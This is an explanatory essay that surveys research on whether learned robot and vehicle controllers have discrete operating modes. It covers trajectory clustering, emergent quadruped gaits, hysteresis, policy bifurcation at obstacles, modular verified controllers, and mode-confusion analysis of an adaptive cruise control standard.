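Gaps between clusters can also come from the recordings. Successive moments of one flight resemble each other, so a handful of flights will form separate clusters. An analyst with a simulator can check a gap by starting the policy in situations halfway between two clusters. If the drone then flies in an intermediate way, the gap was only in the sample.

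### Peaks in a distribution and operating modes

Some research on robot policies uses "mode" in the statistical sense, to mean a peak in the distribution over actions. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) starts from this sense. In one of its tasks, a robot arm has to touch a ball behind an obstacle and can go round either side. A policy trained on demonstrations of both routes has two peaks at the start. Once the arm is on its way round the left side, the policy is effectively committed to that route and only one peak remains. The policy therefore stops having multiple statistical modes just when an onlooker would say that the robot is in a mode, namely passing on the left.

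A policy can have either kind of mode without the other. The racing network gives one command for each set of observations, so it never has more than one peak, but it could still have separate operating modes for braking and accelerating. An arm with more joints than it needs can move its hand along the same path in several ways, so its policy may have several peaks even though someone watching the hand sees only one behaviour.

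Longhini and colleagues therefore look for modes in trajectories. Their policies are diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A fresh sample of noise goes into every action, so no single sample corresponds to a route. The researchers freeze the policy and train a small steering network, which chooses the noise on the basis of the current state and a code *z*. The code stays the same for a whole episode. An inference network tries to guess *z* from the states the robot visits, and the steering network earns a reward when the guess is good, so each code comes to produce a recognisably different trajectory. The reward comes from the inequality

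*I*(*Z*;*S*) ≥ E[log *q*(*z*|*s*) − log *p*(*z*)]

in which *q*(*z*|*s*) is the probability that the inference network gives to the correct code, and *p*(*z*) is the probability of that code before anyone has seen the robot move. The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the visited states reveal about the code. With four equally likely codes, it ranges from zero to log 4, or about 1.39.

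These modes are closer to operating modes than peaks are, but the robot can't switch between them during an episode. In a simulated kitchen, the robot has to complete three of four jobs, involving a microwave, a kettle, a burner and a light switch. Longhini and colleagues count each of the 24 possible sequences as one mode. A person in that kitchen would more likely think of handling the kettle as one mode and handling the microwave as the next, and would want to know when the robot is about to switch.

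Reinforcement learning also tends to remove alternative ways of doing a task. In a task with 24 routes past some obstacles, the policy trained on demonstrations succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on 20 of them. After further training with four standard methods, it reached that success rate on between one and about six. A controller trained for reward alone, such as the racing network, is therefore unlikely to have many alternatives. Even if it has only one route, its behaviour on that route could still divide into operating modes.

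### What a cluster has to do

The autopilot's VERT SPD mode is more than a label that someone has attached to part of a flight, and a cluster that counts as a mode should share the properties that make it so. This gives three tests:

- **Prediction.** Knowing the cluster should help a person to predict what the machine will do next, as knowing that the autopilot is in VERT SPD does.
- **Stability.** The cluster should survive a reasonable change of algorithm, threshold or random seed. Two engineers who study the same autopilot by different means will both find VERT SPD.
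- **Intervention.** Putting the machine into the cluster should change its behaviour as expected, just as selecting VERT SPD makes the aircraft climb at the set rate.

### Does the cluster predict what comes next?

Rishav and colleagues found ten clusters in recordings of HalfCheetah, twelve in a grid world with lava and two goals, and ten in the Atari game Seaquest. They gave the clusters names such as "Jump prep using hind legs", "Stuck at obstacle/wall" and "Filling oxygen". Some of the names imply a prediction. A cheetah preparing to jump should jump soon, but the researchers do not report how often it does. Naming clusters by eye is also unreliable. The researchers describe the same HalfCheetah cluster as running on the hind legs in one part of the paper and on the front legs in another.

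As a check, they trained a separate network to imitate the behaviour in each cluster. They then took a policy trained on all the recordings and assigned each of its actions to the cluster whose imitator came closest. They report high accuracy but give no figure. The check covers only the current action, not the next one, and it assigns every action to a cluster, however poor the closest match.

The recordings also came from partly trained agents, which had reached at most a third of the best performance. Three of the ten Seaquest clusters are named "Exploration Variety", and Rishav and colleagues attribute the repetition to the agents' unfinished training. A finished policy may not produce such clusters. The method could be applied to recordings of one finished policy, but these clusters come from a collection of agents that nobody would put into service.

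Longhini and colleagues measured prediction more directly, although from behaviour to code. In a flat world with four goals, they trained one policy on demonstrations of a single goal, another on two goals and a third on all four, and gave the steering network four codes each time. The estimated mutual information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06. With one goal, the inference network could only guess the code. With two, the most it could learn from the destination was log 2, or about 0.69, because four codes had to share two goals. The estimates fall short of their maximums probably in part because every run starts at the same point, where the code can't be inferred from the state. An onlooker may likewise be unable to tell which way the robot is going until it has gone some distance.

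He and colleagues did not test prediction. Their clusters contain whole trajectories, so a run can be labelled only after it ends. Before using these clusters as modes, an analyst would have to show that people or programs can recognise the right cluster from a run's opening seconds.

### A different threshold, seed or method

The clearest evidence on thresholds comes from He and colleagues, who tested well-trained agents for faults. They trained a challenger on recordings of each agent and counted a starting position as a bug if the challenger earned more reward from it than the original agent did. They then clustered the original agent's runs from these positions. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

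| Task | Bugs found | Clusters, 10% cut | Clusters, 20% cut | Clusters, 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| CartPole | 106 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

In MountainCar, thousands of runs fall into three or four patterns at every cut. He and colleagues attribute this to the environment's few state variables and actions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the count falls from 100 to 4 as the cut loosens, so the number of patterns depends almost entirely on the cut. The two-legged Walker2D has nearly as many clusters as bugs at the strictest cut and still has hundreds at the loosest.

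The result is good evidence that clustering whole runs will not give a short list of modes for a walking robot, but weaker evidence about what one would find within a run. It does not show that Walker2D has hundreds of operating modes. The analysis covers only starting positions that exposed a fault, so it omits the runs in which the agent did at least as well as the challenger. Any shortfall in reward counted as a fault, however small. Most of the faults can't have been falls, since safety testing found only about 252 failures in Walker2D, fewer than the number of clusters at any cut. Each run can also last 1,000 steps, and a robot could use the same gait in all of them and still stumble in different places.

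Rishav and colleagues also varied λ, which changed the number of clusters, and kept the values that gave clusters people could interpret. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain a robot's behaviour, but it makes the ease of naming the clusters poor evidence that the behaviour was already divided that way. Changing the size of the codebook from 16 to 128 entries in the grid world made almost no difference to the prediction error, but they do not report whether the clusters stayed the same.

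Longhini and colleagues trained their steering network with three random seeds for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that could walk to any of four goals. They ran 1,024 episodes with each version and compared how the codes grouped the episodes, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two versions agreed perfectly. In the third, two codes led the robot to the same goal, and its agreement with the others was 0.74. The numbering of the codes differed between versions, so an engineer who put them on a display would have to match them to the goals again after every training run.

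The number of codes also mattered. In one version of the flat world, four codes preserved only three of the four goals after further training, while eight or sixteen preserved all four with one training method. With another method, the larger sets did worse. Longhini and colleagues found that the inference network sometimes treats small differences in position as separate modes, which uses up codes.

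In both experiments, the researchers used recordings of four separate agents they had trained to walk to the four goals as demonstrations, so they knew in advance how the data was divided. Recovering that division shows that the method can work, but whether a policy trained on a single reward has any such division is still open.

In another test with a known answer, the result depended heavily on the algorithm. In *Neural Hybrid Automata*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2021) simulated TCP Reno, a scheme with exactly three modes that computers use to adjust how fast they send data over a network. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, two standard clustering algorithms, one of them hierarchical, scored between 0.20 and 0.31. A third, DBSCAN, reached 0.69 at best. The researchers' own method scored 0.86 when allowed three modes and 0.96 when allowed ten. This method groups pieces of a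 recording by the equation of motion needed to reproduce them, which is also how Henzinger's hybrid automaton distinguishes its modes.

Unstable clusters do not prove that there are no modes, since hierarchical clustering missed modes that certainly existed. Clustering may also have missed modes in Walker2D. But Poli and colleagues first cut their recordings into pieces, for example at sudden jumps, and a network whose commands vary continuously may not produce such jumps.

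Poli and colleagues also show that discrete codes can result from a network's design. In a second system with three modes, they compared a version of their network that had to choose one code at a time with a version that could blend several. The blending version mixed different equations of motion to imitate a single one, and only the version that had to choose kept the codes separate. A VQ-VAE also has to choose one code at a time, so its codes would be discrete even if the behaviour it recorded varied smoothly.

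### Intervening on a cluster

In the most direct intervention, Longhini and colleagues set the code, let ANYmal walk, and noted which goal it approached. Each code consistently led the robot to one goal from varied starting states, with success rates of 89 to 100 percent for the goals that each version covered. Someone who knew the code could have predicted the robot's destination very well.

The code, however, is an input to the steering network that the researchers added. The original policy has only its random noise, and it doesn't store a destination for the length of an episode. The experiment shows that suitable noise can make the policy produce each behaviour reliably. An operator of the robot without the steering network would have no code to read or set.

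The training could also create divisions. Suppose a policy walks in every direction with equal probability. The steering network is rewarded for making the codes easy to tell apart, so it could assign a quarter of the compass to each of four codes. The mutual information would be high and setting a code would have the expected effect, although the original behaviour had no boundaries. The single-goal policy does not rule this out, because it had no range of directions to divide. A better control would be a policy trained on demonstrations spread evenly over all directions.

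For a policy without codes, an analyst can change the policy's behaviour in the region of state space that a cluster occupies. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) does this for Mountain Car. After clustering trajectories in the network's latent space, the researchers noticed episodes that switched inconsistently between clusters. They suspected that the policy had misunderstood the environment there, so they altered its behaviour in one of those regions. They report that the results support their suspicion. The cluster thus led to a testable claim, which is more than a name or a colour provides. However, correcting a policy wherever it acts badly should improve the outcome, whether or not that region is a mode.

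Neither Rishav and colleagues nor He and colleagues intervened on individual clusters. He and colleagues retrained their agents on the runs in which the challenger had done better, and this removed about 98 percent of Walker2D's known safety failures. But they used all these runs together, so the improvement can't be traced to any one pattern.

Recurrent policies allow a cleaner experiment. An analyst can pause a simulated drone and replace the contents of the network's memory with those from another state of the extracted machine, without changing the drone's position or speed. If the drone then behaves as the machine predicts, the memory she replaced serves the same function as `pitch_mode`. With a memoryless network, she can change the cluster only by moving the drone or giving the network false observations, and either change may alter the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the cluster.

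A change to the body can also remove a mode while leaving the code in place. Longhini and colleagues immobilised one joint in one of ANYmal's legs and trained the steering network under that condition. The robot still reached three of the goals in 79 to 98 percent of attempts, but it reached the fourth in 2 percent.

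## The reply that the controlled system settles into operating regimes

The locked joint almost eliminated one of ANYmal's four behaviours, so a network's weights alone do not determine what a robot does. Another reply to the sceptic therefore treats modes as operating regimes of the closed loop, such as gaits. *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2024) describes research that treats gaits this way. According to that research, an animal changes gait when its current one has become so unstable that another would be steadier.

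### Attractors and hysteresis

An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The taxiing aircraft's two stable fixed points were attractors, and a steady gait can be one too. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. A bifurcation is a change in the number or type of attractors as some condition, such as the commanded speed, passes a critical value. Hysteresis means that a system switches regimes at one value as the condition increases and at a different value as it decreases, so between those values its regime depends on its history.

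A single equation can show all four:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³

Suppose an operator controls *r*. At *r* = 0, the system has attractors at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, and an unstable resting point at 0 separates their basins. If the system starts at the lower attractor and the operator slowly raises *r*, *x* stays low until *r* reaches about 0.385, where the lower attractor disappears and *x* moves from about −0.58 to about 1.15. When the operator lowers *r* again, *x* stays high until *r* falls to about −0.385. At *r* = 0.2, *x* could therefore be at either attractor, and the operator can't tell which from *r* alone.

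The equation contains no discrete variable, and its only record of the past is the current value of *x*. A robot with a memoryless network could show hysteresis in the same way, because the motion of its legs would preserve information about the past. Anyone watching the legs could see the gait, but a remote operator who sees only the speed command could not infer it. Hysteresis would be good evidence that two gaits are separate regimes rather than one motion that changes gradually. Its absence would be weaker evidence against separate regimes, since some bifurcations occur without hysteresis.

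### Gaits that nobody programmed

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained controllers for the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. At each step, the reward was

−20|*v*<sub>*x*</sub> − *v*<sub>target</sub>| − *v*<sub>*y*</sub>² − *ω*² − 0.04 *τ*·*q̇* + 20*v*<sub>target</sub>

The first three terms penalise missing the target speed, drifting sideways and turning. The fourth penalises mechanical power, which is each motor's torque times the speed of its joint, summed over 12 motors. The last is a bonus for staying upright. None of the terms concerns the feet or their rhythm.

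At a target speed of 0.375 metres per second, the robot walked, putting its feet down one at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, moving diagonally opposite legs together. At 1.5 it bounced, landing on all four feet at almost the same time and spending about half of each cycle in the air. The real robot used the same footfall patterns as the simulated one. The walk and the trot kept their patterns when the researchers strapped a kilogram of water to the robot, twice the largest load in training. At the highest speed, the robot galloped for a few seconds before it settled into the bounce. Both observations fit the idea of an attractor.

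However, Fu and colleagues trained a separate network for each speed, so these gaits belong to three controllers. When they trained one network on all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds, which wasted energy. To get a single network to cover the whole range, they first trained it to imitate the three separate networks. They also encoded the target speed as a blend of the three training speeds, so that 1.2 metres per second became 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which built three categories into the design. On unstable planks, the robot's footfalls no longer repeated, so a regime found on flat ground may not exist on rough ground.

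Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, obtained several gaits from one network in a single training run. Their energy reward was

exp(−*P* / (1000|*v*<sub>*x*</sub>| + 500|*ω*<sub>*z*</sub>|))

where *P* is the power of all the joints, *v*<sub>*x*</sub> the forward speed and *ω*<sub>*z*</sub> the rate of turning. Dividing by speed turns power into energy per distance, so that the formula does not punish the robot merely for going fast. Other terms rewarded it for following the commanded speed and penalised collisions, jerky commands and a tilted body. A real Go1 robot then accelerated from standstill to 2.5 metres per second and changed its gait on the way:

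| Speed (m/s) | Gait | Footfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Four-beat walk | One foot after another |
| 0.4 to 1.1 | Two-beat walk | Diagonal pairs, with moments when all four feet are down |
| 1.1 to 1.7 | Trot | Diagonal pairs, without such moments and without flight |
| Above 1.7 | Flying trot | Diagonal pairs, with moments when all four feet are in the air |

The result depends on the reward. Without the energy term, the robot bounced at every speed. When the researchers weighted that term 1.5 times as heavily as usual, a simulated robot stopped moving at commanded speeds above 1.9 metres per second.

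The table lists four gaits, but the robot may have had fewer regimes. Suppose each diagonal pair of feet is on the ground for a fraction *d* of every stride and the pairs alternate half a stride apart. If *d* is 0.55, all four feet are down for a tenth of the stride. If it is 0.45, all four are in the air for a tenth, and at 0.5 neither happens. A robot whose *d* fell smoothly as it sped up would pass through the last three gaits without a sudden change. The switch at 0.4 metres per second is a better candidate for a bifurcation because it changes the order of the footfalls, though this too could happen gradually if the two feet of each pair landed closer and closer together in time.

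Terrain can also prompt a switch. Shafiee and colleagues used a controller that gives each leg an oscillator, whose rhythm the network adjusts. For crossing gaps, they left out the links between oscillators that would have fixed the order in which the legs move. In simulation, the robot trotted on flat ground and changed to a pronk, in which all four feet move together, when it reached a row of eight gaps. A real A1 made the same change at four gaps of up to 30 centimetres and went back to trotting after the last one, although it got the distances to the gaps from a matching simulation rather than a camera.

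Avoiding a fall explains the switch from trot to pronk better than saving energy does, because the pronk used more energy per distance. When the researchers forced the robot to walk, trot or bound throughout, it succeeded in only 48, 13 and 25 percent of attempts, respectively. They also trained 64 policies with different reward weights, and the best crossed 99.25 percent of its gaps. An onlooker could predict this robot's behavior with the simple rule that it trots on flat ground and pronks over gaps. Since the onlooker can see the gaps, knowing the robot's current gait would add little.

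### Missing evidence of hysteresis

Liang and colleagues report switching speeds only for a robot that is speeding up. If it also changed from trot to two-beat walk at 1.1 metres per second when slowing down, there would be no hysteresis at that boundary, but if it changed at 0.8, its gait between 0.8 and 1.1 would depend on its history. Their run lasted only about five seconds, and at that acceleration a gait that takes a second to settle would seem to begin half a metre per second too late. Their network receives the previous 30 time steps as input, so any hysteresis could come from the network as well as from the legs.

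The simulated two-legged walker in *Multimodal bipedal locomotion generation with passive dynamics via deep reinforcement learning* switched from walking to running in less than two steps and took about four to return to walking. These step counts measure how long each change took, not the walker's speed when the change began. The command swept its whole range in 0.6 seconds, so the slower return could simply reflect the time the body needs to lose speed. A proper test would raise and lower the command in small increments, let the gait settle after each one, and compare the switching points in the two directions.

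Training does not regularly produce distinct gaits either. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, note that ordinary reinforcement learning on flat ground most often produces a trot. If gait selection and leg control develop together, the policy typically ends up with a single gait. *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025) adds that galloping does not emerge in the frameworks that minimise energy.

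Bellegarda and Ijspeert imposed 11 gaits on one network and trained a second network to choose among them. The second network sometimes switched rapidly between similar gaits, such as the bound and the half-bound, which can happen when two gaits are almost equally good. Each switch is discrete in the software, but a person watching could hardly follow it. Hysteresis in the selection rule would reduce the rapid switching.

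### Why an obstacle can force a choice

The gait experiments show that a learned controller can have regimes, but not that it must have them. An argument from obstacle avoidance shows that some tasks do require a discrete choice.

Suppose a vehicle drives towards an obstacle at constant forward speed and can steer but not stop. Let *y* be its sideways position at the start and *F*(*y*) its sideways position when it draws level with the obstacle. The obstacle, widened to allow for the vehicle's own width, extends from −0.5 to 0.5 metres. The argument has three steps:

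1. The policy's command is a continuous function of the current state, and so is the vehicle's response to it. *F* is therefore continuous as well.
2. From one starting position the vehicle passes on the left, so *F* is above 0.5. From another it passes on the right, so *F* is below −0.5.
3. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values. Some start between these two therefore gives *F* = 0, and the vehicle hits the middle of the obstacle.

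Every value of *F* between −0.5 and 0.5 is a collision, so a band of starting points is unsafe. The argument applies to ReLU and tanh networks because both are continuous. It also applies when such a controller updates its command only at intervals, because a chain of continuous steps is continuous.

A safe controller has to break one of the assumptions. It can switch abruptly between left and right, choose at random, or remember its earlier choice. A random choice helps only if the vehicle sticks to it. If the controller chooses again many times a second, the choices largely cancel out until the vehicle has drifted off the centre line. A controller that always passes on the left also avoids the problem, but it takes a longer route from some starting points.

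Stopping is another option, but it can create an unwanted regime. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes simulations in which a filter keeps a moving point out of a round obstacle. With the initial controller, some runs ended at the obstacle's edge and stayed there. This resting place was an attractor with its own basin, and an operator would probably describe the system there as "stuck". After training, every run reached the goal. The paths suggested that one unstable resting point remained on the edge, where a small disturbance would be enough to dislodge the moving point.

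### Experiments on policy bifurcation

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version using topology. The starting positions can be pictured as a rubber band laid around the obstacle. A continuous policy moves every point of the band towards the goal without tearing the band. If the goal region has no hole, the band could shrink to a point once inside, but it can't get there without crossing the obstacle. So no continuous policy can reach the goal safely in the allotted time from all of these starts. If the starts don't surround the obstacle, a continuous policy may be safe, but only if it always passes the obstacle on the same side.

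Zou and colleagues tested this in two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car had to get round a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the other, a second car approached from the left at constant speed, and the first had to speed up and go first or slow down and let it pass. They compared two standard algorithms that learn continuous policies with one of their own. Theirs outputs two candidate commands, each with a probability, and carries out the more probable one. A tiny change in the car's position can change which candidate is more probable, so the steering can jump.

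All the policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the centre, the continuous ones blended the two and drove almost straight ahead. The researchers then started the car 1 centimetre to the left of the centre line, exactly on it, and 1 centimetre to the right. Their own policy steered clearly to one side each time, while a continuous one changed its steering gradually across the three starts and broke the safety constraint. In a trial with a real warehouse robot moving at 0.3 metres per second, the continuous policy avoided a square obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. The jumping policy avoided it from every starting position tested. The researchers do not report how many trials they ran, so the result illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence of how often such collisions happen.

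They call the jump a policy bifurcation. Unlike a bifurcation of the closed loop, it does not require an attractor to appear or disappear. In the first task, a car that passes on the left returns to the same path as one that passes on the right, so both could start in the basin of a single attractor. By Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, the two cars are in different modes while passing, because their futures differ. But the closed loop does not settle into passing on the left the way it settles into a trot. The argument therefore shows that there are discrete choices, but only some of these will also be choices between operating regimes.

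### Noise and a remembered choice

An abrupt switch is not always safe either, because the vehicle's measured position may be wrong. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a policy to steer a vehicle past an obstacle using five steering commands, so its output could only change in jumps. It steered left when the vehicle was left of centre and right when it was right of centre. With measurement errors of up to 0.1, vehicles that started 0.15 to either side got past the obstacle. For one that started in the centre, the measurements kept indicating the wrong side, so it alternated between steering left and right, and crashed. In a simpler task, a point moving on a circle got stuck directly opposite its target, where the two ways round are equally long.

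They fixed this with hysteresis. They trained one policy for each side, let the two areas overlap around the centre, and added a variable *q* that records which policy is active. The vehicle switches policies only when it leaves the current policy's area, so errors smaller than the overlap can't make it switch back and forth. Starting from 0.055 on either side, the vehicle now passed left or right depending on the initial value of *q*. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) uses a similar switch in a controller that isn't learned, and proves that this controller avoids the obstacle and reaches its target.

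The variable *q* plays the same role as `pitch_mode`. Two vehicles in the same place can go on to behave differently, and only *q* distinguishes them. Adding *q* makes the vehicle safer, but it also makes mode confusion possible for a person who can see the vehicle but not the variable. However, the researchers added *q* by hand, after ordinary training had produced a policy without such a variable and the vehicle had crashed under it.

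### Few choices, visible choices and steep slopes

A system can face many forced choices. A drone that flies past ten posts in a row can take up to 1,024 combinations of left and right. An analyst could reduce these to two modes, "passing the next post on the left" and "passing it on the right", but only if the drone's approach to one post doesn't depend on which side it will take at the next.

An observer may also be unable to tell in time which regime the system will enter. In the driving task, the car went left from one starting position and right from another 2 centimetres away. A pedestrian beside the road could not see such a small difference, so she would learn which way the car was going only once it had begun to turn. Mode names would help her describe the turn afterwards, but they would not help her predict it.

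A trained network may replace the jump with a continuous but very steep slope, which leaves a narrow band of starting positions from which the vehicle goes neither left nor right. Zou and colleagues limited the steepness of their network to discourage this, so that the jump would come from choosing between the two candidates. In the example with the one-metre obstacle, *F* changes, on average, 100 times as fast as the starting position within a band 1 centimetre wide.

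Such a band is easy to miss. The continuous policies seemed to satisfy the safety constraint when Zou and colleagues tested them from a limited number of random starts. If the unsafe band is 1 centimetre wide and the starts are drawn uniformly at random from 4 metres of road, 100 tests have about a 78 percent chance of missing it. An analyst who missed the band and listed only two modes, left and right, would leave out the starts that lead to a collision.

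## The reply that modes should be built into the controller

An analyst who looks for modes in a finished policy may list the wrong ones. An engineer can instead define the modes first and train networks to fit them. De Priester and colleagues did something similar when they added the variable *q*, which kept their vehicle to one side of an obstacle. Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of the sceptic's case, since they accept that a single network may have no usable modes and recommend building something else.

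One way to build modes into a learned controller is to divide the task among several networks and have software select which one is in control. Another is to use one network for all the driving and surround it with conventional mode logic that has states such as "engaged" and "standby".

### One mode for each kind of track segment

In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues divided up the task of driving a simulated F1/10 race car round a track without touching the walls. The controller sets the steering ten times a second, and its only input is 21 distances from a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres. It isn't given the track layout in advance, or the car's position or speed.

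The researchers assumed that every track consists of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind is a mode of a hybrid automaton. The automaton allows a transition from the end of any segment to the start of any kind of segment, so it covers every track that these segments can form.

Each mode has a precondition, which is the set of states in which the car may enter the segment, and a postcondition, which is the set of states in which it must leave. The researchers then had to prove two claims:

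1. From every state in a mode's precondition, the car reaches that mode's postcondition without touching a wall.
2. When the car crosses into the next segment from any state in a postcondition, it is in the precondition of the next mode.

If the car starts in a precondition, it reaches the end of the segment safely by claim 1, and claim 2 ensures that claim 1 then applies again. By induction, the car completes any sequence of segments, however long.

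A program chose the conditions by running the trained controller from random starting states, recording which starts led to crashes and where the other runs ended, and computing the smallest boxes that fitted these records. The precondition was the same for all five modes. The car has to enter between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall of a track 1.5 metres wide, within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, at 2.4 metres per second. This makes the car easy to predict where segments meet, however it drives within them.

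Ivanov and colleagues proved both claims, slightly enlarging the boxes for the turns. Some cases took more than 60 hours of computing. For comparison, they also trained single networks with up to 256 units per layer on a whole track, and none completed a lap. They grant that a larger network or a different reward might have succeeded. This failure is weak evidence against single networks in general, because MonoRace's drone flew whole tracks with one small network.

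A mode can be built into a controller without having a behaviour of its own. Ivanov and colleagues trained only two steering networks for the five modes, one for 90-degree right turns and one for 120-degree right turns. For left turns, the software mirrors the scan and reverses the steering. On straights, it uses the network for 90-degree right turns, which also keeps the car near the middle of a straight track. "Straight" and "90-degree right" are therefore separate modes with the same steering rule, and a person who mistook one for the other could still predict the next steering command correctly.

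### A mode predictor can be wrong

Nobody tells the car which segment it is in, so Ivanov and colleagues trained a mode predictor made of six more networks. One of them, μ, names the mode that the car is entering. The other five are exit detectors, one for each mode, which output 1 when the car seems to have left that mode and 0 otherwise. If *o*<sub>*k*</sub> is the scan at step *k*, the predicted mode is

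*q*<sub>*k*</sub> = *q*<sub>*k*−1</sub> if the exit detector for *q*<sub>*k*−1</sub> outputs 0

*q*<sub>*k*</sub> = μ(*o*<sub>*k*</sub>) if it outputs 1

This controller has a real counterpart to `pitch_mode`. The value *q* is stored in memory, where an engineer can read it, and it selects the steering rule. A light that shows the current mode would again take only a few lines of code, but it would show the predictor's prediction about the segment, which is sometimes wrong.

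A sharp turn beyond the scanner's range produces the same scan as a straight. In the simulations, the predictor sometimes output the wrong mode far from a turn and the right one as the car came closer. The proof allows for these errors because claim 1 covers the whole controller, including its wrong predictions. The proof rules out crashes, but a display could still show "straight" to someone who is looking at a bend.

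The predictor also reintroduces hidden transitions. The autopilot had a written rule for entering ALT CAP, but the F1/10 car changes mode at an unwritten boundary in a 21-dimensional space of scans. A bystander who sees the walls can't see the 21 distances in a scan, so she can't tell when the car will begin to treat the corner as a turn. An analyst could let the mode change at any time, as in Rushby's loose models, but this might cause many false alarms.

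### Handing over from one network to another

Switching can also make a controller drive worse, even if it is always given the right mode. *SAC-MoE* (D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a race car on a track with patches of different grip. One controller had a separately trained network for each of three friction levels. At every step, the simulator gave it the true surface, and it used the network trained on the closest friction level. The table compares its crash rate over 200 runs with those of two controllers that received no information about the surface.

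| Surfaces on the track | Separate networks, told the surface | One network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium grip | 100% | 82% | 24% |
| Low and high grip | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| Low, medium and high grip | 100% | 73% | 40% |

On low grip alone, the separate networks crashed in 19 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent for the mixture. Specialisation therefore helped until the car crossed from one surface to another. In a simpler driving example, a switching controller sometimes got stuck at a boundary, alternating between two networks with conflicting objectives.

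Each of these networks had trained as if the car would never leave its surface. Ivanov and colleagues' second claim guards against this problem, because it requires each mode to leave the car where the next one can take over. The crashes are good evidence against joining networks that have never trained on a handover, but weaker evidence against built-in modes. Some of the component networks were also poor, since the switching controller crashed in 89 percent of runs with only high grip.

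The mixture of experts contains four sub-networks and a learned router. For each part of the encoded observation, the router picks two experts and blends their outputs. D'Souza and colleagues found that the controller used its experts in different patterns on surfaces with very different friction, and spread the work over more experts on slippery surfaces. It was the more robust controller in this experiment, but because it blends its experts, it has no single active mode that a display could show.

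Engineers can also let a large language model choose the modes. In *LEMCA*, Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman (2026) had one write a short program that lists a controller's modes, the sensors each mode may use, and the rule for switching. For a cart that swings up a pole and balances it, the program had one mode for each phase. For a robot crossing a cluttered area, it had "cruise", "alert" and "panic". The aim was to reduce sensing and computation. In tests, all of them simulated, the controllers used at least 20 percent less in most settings than suitable single-mode designs. The navigating robot used about a tenth as much, but its switching followed written rules and was not learned.

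Where the switching is learned, training has three stages:

1. The controllers learn while the simulator applies the written switching rule, using full knowledge of the situation.
2. Each mode gets a monitor, a network that learns to imitate the rule from that mode's sensors.
3. The researchers freeze the monitors and train the controllers further, with the monitors now deciding when to switch.

The third stage lets the controllers adapt to the monitors' errors, which should help performance. But it also means the readable program no longer shows exactly when the machine switches. A divergence analysis of that program would check the design rather than the machine's actual switching, which depends on the monitors.

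Using fewer sensors can make a monitor's errors harder to correct. In one task, a cup has to catch a ball on a string, and the design that Krishna and colleagues highlight turns off every sensor after the catch. The monitor can use only the current mode's sensors, so if something knocked the ball out of the cup, the monitor would presumably not detect it, and the machine would stay in the mode for a caught ball.

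### Mode logic around a single network

Conventional mode logic avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't divide the driving. Suppose a car has three outer modes: Standby, Engaged and Take-over Request. In Standby, the person drives. In the other two, a neural network drives, and in Take-over Request the car also prompts the person to take control. A button engages the network, and the brake pedal returns the car to Standby. The software issues a request when it classifies the situation as too difficult for the network, and withdraws the request if the difficulty passes.

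Rushby's search would apply to this logic unchanged, because everything the network does happens within a mode. If a driver believes that gripping the wheel after a request puts him in charge, the search would find a disagreement after he presses the button, the car issues a request, and he grips the wheel. He now thinks he is driving, but the car is still in Take-over Request and will return to Engaged if the difficulty passes. The designer could fix this by adding a rule that gripping the wheel returns the car to Standby.

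The part of the software that decides when to issue a request may itself be learned. The search can account for this by treating the request as an event that may occur at any time while the network is engaged. However, it won't reveal a missing request. If a driver expects a request before roadworks and none comes, the driver will be surprised, although nothing has happened in the model.

### The adaptive cruise control standard

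The 23 violations of determinism that Byrnes and Sturton reported in 2019 come from real mode logic of this general kind. They checked ISO 15622:2018, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. They also found 52 transitions that violated at least one property about whether the interface effectively communicates the system's internal state to the driver. The standard is a written specification, and the version they modelled has no neural network and no take-over request, so their results concern the kind of logic that might surround a network.

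Byrnes and Sturton later checked the same standard more fully in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*. Their model has seven modes: Off, Standby, Speed Control, Following, Hold (stopped behind a stationary car), Override (while the driver presses the accelerator) and Error.

They looked for possible confusions without writing down a mental model. For three of their four properties, they compared two copies of the machine that agreed on certain information and checked whether the copies could still end up in different modes. If the copies can, a driver with only that information can't reliably predict the next mode, however good his mental model is. The fourth property needs only one copy.

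| Property | What it requires | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The current mode, all the system's variables, the driver's input and the input from the surroundings fix the next mode | 46 | 24 |
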